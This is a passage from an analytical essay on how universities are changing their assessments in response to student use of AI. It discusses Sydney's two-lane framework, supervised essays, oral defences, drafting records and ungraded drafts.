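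Corbin and colleagues argue that colleges rely mostly on instructions, including the traffic-light labels that some instructors use to show how much AI use a task allows. A driver who runs a red light may be fined, but usually nobody can tell whether a student has ignored a red label. They call this an "enforcement illusion". They based their argument on an analysis of well-known frameworks and did not test what students do. One of them, Liu, also helped design a rival system at the University of Sydney.

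Still, the evidence on student behavior mostly supports them. Instructions seem to work best on students who already want to comply. Many applicants to the US master's program signed a no-AI statement and then submitted essays that a detector classed as AI-written. The Boston University students stayed well within their AI limit, but they had chosen an experimental section.

It isn't always obvious which changes are structural. One example of a structural change in Duke Kunshan University's guide for its teachers is asking students to reflect on which tasks they gave to AI and where they overruled it, but a chatbot can write that reflection too. A better test of a change is whether the teacher would notice if a student ignored it.

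Redesigning assessments is also slow. Carrigan (2026) is sympathetic to the structural approach but fears that trust in degrees could collapse before poorly funded universities finish the redesign.

### What England's regulator concluded

England's university regulator, the Office for Students, also wants universities to change their assessments. For their joint project *Making AI work for students* (2026), the regulator and Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, gathered the views of more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions between June and September 2026. Participants in the roundtables, workshops and interviews included senior leaders, teaching staff and 91 students or student representatives, according to *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (McVitty, 2026).

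The regulator concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge or skills the assessments are meant to test. Universities usually can't be certain whether a student has followed the AI policy, and students are often unclear about what it allows. "Secure" assessments, which prevent students from using AI, "will often be the most effective" remedy.

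Some newspapers took this as a call to bring back traditional exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that the word "traditional" appears only once in the report, in a passing reference to another university's list of options. The regulator also favours carefully designed assessments that use AI the way people do at work.

The participants were not a random sample, so their views can't show how many essays AI writes. But the main conclusion hardly depends on the sample, since any instructor can check it by giving the assignment to a chatbot. McVitty complains that the conclusions are fairly obvious, and that universities need more help with how to change their assessments than with what to aim for.

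Courses have a lot to change, since more than 90 percent of UK students say they have been assessed with take-home essays, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). *The Perfect Storm*, a July 2026 report by the UK's Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), cites a survey in which 65 percent of students said their assessments had changed because of AI, up from 32 percent in 2024. But one of the most routine changes the agency found was a cover sheet on which students declare their AI use, and students may not declare all of it.

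### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has gone further than most by giving up on AI bans wherever it can't enforce them. It sorts every assessment into one of two "lanes", which University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* sets out:

| | Secure (Lane 1) | Open (Lane 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Checking what students have learned | Helping students learn |
| Supervision | In person | Not secured |
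| Use of AI | The examiner decides | Instructors can't ban or restrict it |
| Examples | Exams, supervised writing, oral exams | Essays, reports, theses, portfolios of drafts |

The take-home essay is therefore an open assessment, and a Sydney instructor can advise students against having AI write it but can't forbid it. The university also rejects traffic lights for open work. University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* explains that any rule the university can't enforce makes marks less meaningful, because they then depend partly on who obeyed.

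Sydney doesn't want to secure every assessment, because supervision is expensive and intrusive. In 2024 its students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions but sat only about 290,000 exams and in-semester tests. The university plans to put secure assessments at milestones in a degree, such as the end of a year, instead of in every course. For a humanities degree, it suggests that students practise analysing texts in courses that have only open assessments, then take a course with several short supervised writing tasks and an oral.

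The plan relies on students doing the open work themselves because they know a secure test is coming. That is a reasonable incentive, but students tend to overestimate how much AI helps them learn, as they did at Middlebury. A student who has AI write her essays for a year may believe she is ready for the exam.

The arrangement also suits a three-year degree better than first-year composition, which may be the only writing course a student takes. An American college that copied Sydney's open lane without its later tests would no longer be checking whether students can write. QAA found that two-lane systems in the UK were more often planned than in use.

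### Essays written in class

Supervised writing is the simplest secure assessment. Someone watches while students write by hand or on a computer that blocks the internet and other programs. In 2026–27 the University of Chicago Law School is testing this approach in all its required first-year core courses, where students take exams in class without the internet, electronic files or apps. The same format is the default in elective courses, though instructors can choose another. Some law professors elsewhere are returning to handwritten finals, according to ABA Journal's *University of Chicago Law School restricts AI, bans personal devices for 1Ls*.

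Supervision makes it much more likely that the student wrote the text, but does not guarantee it. Sydney warns that supervisors now have to control smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (September 2026) covered a case in New Zealand that an expert called "the tip of the iceberg". If the instructor announces the question beforehand, a student can also memorise a chatbot's argument.

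The larger problem is that students have little time to revise in class. In a 50-minute session, the student who revised his *Antigone* thesis twice would probably have handed in the first version. The law school concedes that supervised writing loses the "sustained and independent effort across hours, days, and weeks" that a long paper requires.

Students can still discover some ideas by writing for an hour, judging by the fast drafters in Baaijen and Galbraith's keystroke study. But fast drafting was also associated with worse essays, so an instructor who grades in-class essays for structure and polish may give low marks to some of the students who discovered the most by writing them.

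Instructors could have students write an essay in class over several meetings, but this takes a lot of teaching time. A ten-hour essay would fill 12 meetings of 50 minutes, or four weeks of a course that meets three times a week. For a composition class of 20, the lost teaching time is the main drawback, because the class already has a room and a teacher. Large lecture courses also have to find bigger rooms and pay supervisors.

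Having to write without books in class may not much affect how well students learn the material, since Arnold, Eliseev and colleagues found that students learned as much from essays written from memory as from open-book ones. But their experiments don't show what students gain by returning to a draft after a few days, as they can with a take-home essay. That matters more to the argument that writing is a way of thinking.

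In-class essays are more clearly useful for measuring what students can do unaided. An instructor who also collects take-home work can compare the two, and may find a gap like the one in the cover-letter experiments. She could assign long take-home essays and use short in-class ones to check what students can do alone, applying Sydney's idea within a single course.

Time limits are hard on students who write slowly for reasons unrelated to their thinking, such as dyslexia, a hand injury, or writing in a second or third language. Chicago makes exceptions for disabled students as the law requires. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn partly with the tools universities now treat as a threat. Universities can meet some of these students' needs in an exam room with extra time or an offline computer that reads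 text aloud, and instructors can ignore small errors in English. It is harder to accommodate a student who needs several days and many false starts to organise an argument.

### Defending a paper aloud

Chicago's law school still requires every student to write a substantial research paper to graduate. Starting with students who entered their second year in 2026, each must also discuss the paper in person with the supervising professor, either one-on-one or in a class presentation. The professor asks about the paper's reasoning and what follows from it. Students can still write the paper over weeks, wherever they like.

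An oral defence checks whether students understand their papers, not who wrote them. If the *Antigone* student had taken his final thesis from a chatbot, he might be unable to tell a professor why it mentions a husband. But he could also spend an evening studying the chatbot's essay and explain it well. Either the questions were too easy, or reading gave him much of the understanding that writing is supposed to give. The second would be evidence against the claim that other activities can't replace composing. A professor could learn more by raising an objection that the paper doesn't discuss, because the student would have to use the argument instead of repeating it.

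The University of Sydney uses oral assessment in Writing and Rhetoric: Academic Essays, a course much closer to first-year composition. The university says students first submit a short research essay, then take part in a scenario-based conversation. It has published more detail about a second-year microbiology and immunology course in *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM*. More than 400 students each had a ten-minute conversation about a case. They saw the scenarios beforehand, but not the follow-up questions or a "curveball" that changed the problem.

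The teachers say that results on the oral exam closely tracked those on the supervised final, which is encouraging, but they give no figures. The two exams may also measure the same thing, so it is unclear what the oral adds. Some students said that they studied more thoroughly and still remembered the reasoning months later. Others found the conversation stressful or doubted that ten minutes was fair.

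Sydney ran three or four conversations in parallel, for four or five hours a day, on seven days. That comes to 84 to 140 hours of assessors' time, or about 13 to 21 minutes per student, not counting training, practice sessions or checks on the marking. The teachers compare this with the 15 minutes or more needed to mark a 3,000-word report. The comparison is fair if the conversation replaces a report, but in the writing course it follows an essay, so the instructor has to mark the essay and hold the conversation. Someone teaching four composition sections of 20 students each would spend more than 13 extra hours on each round of ten-minute conversations. The University of Melbourne's *Implementing Interactive Oral Assessments* notes that the workload varies widely, though some staff find it comparable to marking essays.

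Scheduling oral exams can also cause problems. Students complained when the University of Queensland held some at night and on weekends, according to 凤凰网's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese news report. Evening slots are especially hard for students who have jobs or look after relatives.

Orals favour people who speak easily under pressure. Hanna, in *Interactive Orals*, recommends them to colleagues at the Australian National University's business college, where some classes have as many as 130 students. But she warns that students whose first language isn't English may dislike them and that some disabled students may need an alternative. Sydney told its microbiology students that it would not grade accents or grammar, and gave them practice with classmates, future assessors and an optional voice chatbot. It also recorded every conversation so that it could check the marks. Recordings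 protect students from careless marking, but the university then holds video or audio of nervous students, and it should say when it will delete the files.

Chicago lets the professor hold the conversation after either a complete draft or the final version. Holding it after a draft is better for thinking because the student can still use what comes up, whereas a conversation after the final version only checks the work. In the University of Melbourne's *Interactive Oral Assessments in practice*, a student recalls that the questions "helped me identify confusing parts in my essay", which the student could then revise. This is a single positive account chosen by the university, but it describes the kind of revision that timed writing leaves out.

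### Keeping a record of the drafting

Process records are meant to show how a text developed. Students may hand in notes and drafts, share a word processor's version history, or write in software that logs every keystroke. Goldbach (2026) argues for these records in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. He writes that a student may have to rebuild a collapsed argument in the fourth draft of an essay, and he thinks universities should assess that work because it is where the learning happens. Goldbach founded a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, so he has a financial interest in this argument.

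This method of checking authorship fits the writing-as-thinking argument best in principle, because students can take their time and the instructor can see their revisions. The record of the *Antigone* essay would show "although" appearing in the second thesis and the problem it led to. A student writing the essay in class might never have got that far.

A record of drafting is weaker evidence of authorship than Goldbach suggests. He argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of drafts because it produces only a finished text. But a chatbot can produce rough drafts on request, and a student can retype its essay from a phone, pausing and correcting along the way. Sydney classes portfolios of drafts as open work, so it doesn't rely on them to establish who did the writing. The effort of faking a record may put off a student who is short of time, but not a determined one.

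Records can also change how students write. Staff told QAA that assessing the process can make students feel constantly assessed and could create a culture of surveillance. Some students felt that it checked for cheating more than for learning. Students also described adding errors to finished work to make it seem human, and they could as easily add false starts to a draft. Students who know that a teacher may read every deleted sentence have a reason not to try out foolish or unpopular ideas, even though drafting is for trying out ideas.

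Grading the record causes a further problem, because good writers work in different ways. Some outline first and write steadily, while others discover their argument by writing pages they later throw away. A student who plans an essay while walking leaves almost no trace of that planning. One who dictates may add whole paragraphs at once, which can look like pasted text in a log. Instructors who reward visible revision would penalise both students, and the one who dictates may be doing so because of a disability.

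Checking how students wrote their essays also requires a lot of reading. One staff member told QAA of a "ripple of fear" among assessors at the prospect of 70 pages of evidence. An instructor with 80 students can't read four drafts of every essay closely. Software can summarise the logs, but its summary may become another score that the instructor trusts without being able to check.

Chicago's first-year legal writing course has a more modest version. Students do some writing without AI, which the law school treats as the foundation, and also use AI for research, revision and working through drafts. They review both the writing and the AI use with their instructors. The course still relies partly on trust, since students do much of the writing outside class. But the instructor can ask why a student accepted a suggested sentence, which is more useful than knowing when she pasted it in.

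For most writing courses, it seems better to have students keep their own records and show them when they want advice or need to answer an accusation. Students would then control who sees their early drafts. But sharing would no longer be voluntary if instructors suspected anyone who declined.

### Taking grades off the drafts

Students may also delegate less to AI if a draft can't lower their grade, which is a new reason to follow Murray's advice and leave drafts ungraded. Specification grading is a more structured version of this approach. The instructor publishes a list of requirements, such as "answers one serious objection", and marks each piece of work as meeting them or not. Students can usually revise work that falls short, and their course grade depends on how much of their work eventually meets the requirements.

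Sydney has discussed something similar, in which work in its open lane would be pass/fail and only secure assessments would get grades. It refers to some evidence that pass/fail grading helps in courses that mainly teach skills, but gives no results. It also suggests that open work may deserve more weight than secure work, because students put more effort into it. These ideas are hard to combine because, as Sydney recognises, marks motivate students, so removing them could reduce that effort as well as the temptation to cheat.

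Contractor and Reyes's economic model gives a reason for concern, because in it the hope of a better grade makes an indifferent student learn. Once an essay meets the requirements, improving it earns nothing extra, and a chatbot can easily meet most written requirements. Ungraded drafting therefore reduces the pressure to delegate without making delegation harder, and it probably does most for students who want to write but fear writing badly.

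It helps some of the students whom timed exams and orals disadvantage. A second-language writer can revise until her argument is clear, and a disabled student can work at his own speed without asking for an exemption. Nobody has to record their keystrokes. Instructors spend less time deciding between a B and a B-plus, but more time reading revised drafts.

A composition course could combine ungraded drafts with some supervised work. Students might spend one class writing down by hand what they think about *Antigone* and why, then develop the essay at home over two weeks. The instructor would read an ungraded draft, talk to each student about it for ten minutes, and grade the revised essay along with a short in-class response to a new objection. A student could still have a chatbot write the draft, but he would have to explain why his view had changed since the handwritten page and defend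 his new view without help.
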